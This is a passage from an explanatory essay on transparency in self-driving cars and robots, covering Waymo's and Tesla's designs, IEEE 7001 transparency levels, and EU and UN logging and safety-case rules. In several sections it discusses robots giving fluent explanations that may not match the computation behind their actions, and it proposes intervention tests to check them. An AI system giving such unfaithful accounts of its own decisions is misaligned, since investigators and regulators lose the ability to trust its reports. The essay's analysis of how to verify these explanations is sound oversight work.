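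The check may also be less independent than it sounds, because Waymo says the world decoder generates both the paths and the signals for validating them. If the encoder misses a row of traffic cones, the decoder may propose a path through the closed lane. Unless the validation layer has another source of information, it may fail to reject that path. Waymo's cars drove into a freeway closure in November 2026 despite having a validation layer.

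### What a label leaves out

The first argument for the simpler design is that readable steps lose information. In early driverless cars, programmers decided how to describe each object. A record for another vehicle might contain its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. The record had no place to note that the driver was looking the other way, so the planner could not take this into account even when the cameras had captured it.

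In the Uber crash in Tempe, the software lost information about the woman's movement because it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her label. Tesla and Wayve could fairly cite this as a failure of hand-written connections between modules. Their opponents could reply that investigators found the fault because the modules produced labels that could be recorded.

In the Understanding AI article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the journalist Timothy Lee quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, who recalled that the company used to prefer separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug". Tesla gave them up because it found human values very hard to write down as code. A programmer would have to specify, for instance, how long a car should wait behind a delivery van before crossing the centre line, whereas a network can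 learn this from recordings of human drivers.

Supporters of a single network also argue that it should improve faster as data and computing power grow. They cite the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple methods on a large scale often beat more elaborate designs. Wayve also argues that its network adapts more easily to new cities.

The argument about lost information is strong, and Waymo largely accepts it. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Lee that nobody can list a set of variables that is enough for good driving. Waymo has also replaced many small modules with a few large models, so that data determines what matters instead of "brittle human priors". The argument about faster improvement is a forecast that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the companies' statements. Elluswamy's remark about debugging is more useful evidence, because he chose the less readable design.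 He evidently thinks readable parts help with diagnosis and repair but aren't worth the loss in driving ability.

Every company in this dispute stands to gain from the position it takes. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with years of driverless testing. Wayve raised $1 billion in 2024, and Lee writes that the promise of a radically different approach impressed its investors. Optimism about self-driving has also raised Tesla's share price.

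Lee suspects that the designs are more alike than either side wants to admit. If Waymo removed its sensor fusion encoder, he writes, the rest would closely resemble the systems at Tesla and Wayve. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Lee could not find out how it works. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, which can still have separate parts. Lee expects that Wayve will have to add more easily tested parts, if it hasn't already, before it can sell its system widely.

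Waymo's low crash rate doesn't settle the dispute. Its cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, so nobody can tell from the crash rate how much the readable objects contribute to safety.

### Did the planner use the list?

For anyone who wants to know why a car braked, the most important word in Waymo's description is "additional". The readable objects are additional to the embeddings, so the path depends on both:

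path = D(L, E)

In Uber's software, the planner worked from labels and predicted paths, so the investigators' timeline showed what the planner had relied on. Waymo's design has a world decoder, a readable list and embeddings. If the list contained a pedestrian 12 metres ahead but the car braked because of something unrelated in the embeddings, the log would look the same as if the car had braked for the pedestrian.

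Engineers could test this by rerunning the scene in simulation with the pedestrian deleted from L and E unchanged. If the car still braked at the same moment, its braking didn't depend on that entry. If it drove on, engineers would have to rule out that the mismatch between L and E had confused the decoder before concluding that the entry mattered. Trinh and colleagues ran a similar test on a robot arm's written reasoning. Neither of Waymo's posts reports such an experiment.

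Waymo could remove E to guarantee that the planner uses the list, but the planner would then lose any information the list leaves out. The network might also use the entries in ways that their labels don't suggest, as Motional's car probably did with its concepts.

The list probably explains the validation layer better than it explains the planner. Waymo writes that the readable representations make safety checks in the car possible, so when the layer blocks a path because of a pedestrian, the list is likely to be part of the cause. A log of blocked paths would then be good evidence of why the car rejected a path, but much weaker evidence of why the model proposed that path or chose one safe path over another.

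The list can help an investigator even if it is a by-product. If a clearly visible cyclist never appears in it, engineers should look at perception first, but they would still have to check whether the embeddings contained information about the cyclist.

### Five audiences, five levels

Engineers have also tried to define how transparent a robot is without prescribing how to build it. The engineering association IEEE accepted standard 7001-2021 in December 2021, and Winfield, Watson and colleagues published it in March 2022 as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. It serves the same five groups as the draft, from users to lawyers. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent.

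In their 2021 paper on the draft, Winfield and colleagues explain how they made transparency testable. Each level describes a property that an assessor can find to be present or absent. These are shortened versions of the draft levels for two of the groups:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describes how the robot will behave | A device records the surroundings before and during an accident |
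| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive display or simulation | A log stores sensor inputs, commands and movements, with times |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows a common standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if … ?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | No definition | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

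One worked example is a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes from an imaginary company, nextVac. Its users get a manual and an interactive guide, but no "why" function, because the robot has few behaviours. Lights and sounds show passers-by what it is doing. Certifiers get a simulation of the robot and descriptions of how nextVac tested it. Investigators get a log of high-level decisions without the reasons for them, because nextVac considers the reasons unnecessary for a simple robot that doesn't learn. Lawyers can consult complete records of the company's quality management and ethical risk assessment.

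The example shows that the standard's main strength is making a company explain why it left something out. It also shows a difficulty with robots that learn. Their behaviour is the hardest to work out from the design, so a log of reasons would be most useful for them, but their makers are the least able to provide one. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this when they ask whether a neural network counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it but can't understand its behaviour.

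It is also easier to test whether a robot gives an explanation than whether the explanation is true. The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of an action, so a false explanation doesn't qualify. But an assessor who presses the "why" button and hears a fluent answer still doesn't know whether it is true. To check this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), the assessor would have to change the stated reason and see whether the robot's action changes.

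The draft also sets a low minimum. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and a user manual can be enough for that. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that calling a robot "compliant" without giving its level for every group is misleading.

### What European law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers factory robots along with many other machines, but it doesn't fully apply yet. IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety, lists January 20, 2027, as the corrected date on which the EU repeals the older Machinery Directive.

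The new regulation's main recording rule applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. Their control systems must record data on the decision-making of safety software and keep it for one year. A second log, which covers interventions and new versions of safety software, must remain available for five years. Both exist only to show a national authority that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements, if the authority makes a reasoned request.

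These clauses therefore give an injured worker no right to the data, though other laws may. The data may also leave out what the worker wants to know. If the bowl arm has a system that stops it when a hand comes near, the data covers that system's decisions. It probably doesn't cover the decision to close the gripper, unless gripping counts as a safety function. A lawyer might argue that it does, since the same part of the regulation requires particular attention to preventing objects held by a machine from falling. It is also debatable whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory is "self-evolving".

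Where relevant, makers of such machines must also adapt them to tell operators, in a way they can understand, what the machines are going to do and why. Many current robots do less than this. But the clause doesn't separately require the explanation to match the computation behind the movement, so a manufacturer might try to satisfy it with generated text that had little influence on what the robot did.

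The EU's AI Act of 2024 has broader requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. They must record events automatically, come with technical documentation, be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and allow human oversight. As adopted, the act lets authorities demand source code only when they need it to judge compliance and have found tests, audits and documents insufficient. That limits how often companies have to reveal secrets. However, a neural network's source code reveals little about what the network learned, which is mostly stored in its weights.

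The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons include late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. A type of system already on the market when the rules start can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

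The same amendment removes machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them, but notes that the effect will depend on rules the Commission has yet to write. In December 2026, a factory in Europe can therefore still install a robot arm that meets none of the recording requirements described here.

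### Auditing the company as well as the car

The United Nations' new rules for driverless cars combine audits, tests and monitoring. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on June 24. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of its driving system. It must then test the car in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that its test environments are credible. Once the cars are in service, it must monitor and report on their performance. Each car must also store safety-relevant data for oversight.

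The manufacturer brings this evidence together in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

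Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires a car to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Crash comparisons like Waymo's can't show that a car meets this standard, because their benchmark is the average driver, so there is good reason to require inspection. The European Union gives a related reason in its own approval rules for automated vehicles, which is that the systems are so complex that tests need to be supported by the manufacturer's documents.

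None of these elements requires a network that people can read. Auditors inspect how the company finds and fixes faults, which may reveal a careless process but not what the network has learned. A car with a single end-to-end network could qualify if its maker assembled a convincing safety case. Readable steps would make the safety case easier to assemble because the maker could test each part separately, so the rules give makers a reason to build transparent systems.

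The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185, which they would use to approve vehicles. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will enter into force around the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules as a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

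### The price of openness

A company that published its weights would let competitors copy years of work. Companies can avoid most of this loss by giving access only to regulators or investigators under a duty of confidentiality. But people harmed by a robot then depend on an authority to look at the evidence for them, much as the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case at first depended on Tesla.

Security is a more difficult objection, because access to a network's weights helps attackers as well as auditors. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy is often the first line of defence. But secrecy is a weak defence if thousands of robots carry the same weights and somebody can extract them by taking one robot apart. Even so, a regulator has little reason to require publication of the weights when confidential access would serve the same purpose.

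Companies can also produce a great deal of paper that informs nobody, such as manuals that no user reads. More data isn't necessarily better either. A VLA the size of OpenVLA has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, and handles roughly 280 image patches and pieces of text at every step. At two bytes per number, its activations take up about

280 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 73 megabytes

for a single decision. At five decisions a second, that comes to about 1.3 terabytes an hour, nearly all of which nobody would ever read.

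Manufacturers can get most of the benefit of recording activations at far lower cost. If they keep the camera images, the instruction, the robot's state, any random numbers and an exact copy of the weights, an engineer can later recompute the activations and try interventions on them. The copy of the weights is essential because a log showing which version was running won't help an investigator if the manufacturer has deleted that version. The EU's five-year rule covers the log of versions, but not the versions themselves.

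A law requiring every robot decision to come from a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends would rule out all current vision-language-action models (VLAs), including those that work safely behind a fence. It seems more sensible to require records that make a later investigation possible, and to demand more where a robot can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. If a manufacturer offers a readable explanation as evidence of safety, regulators should also ask for an experiment showing that the robot behaves differently when engineers change what the explanation describes.
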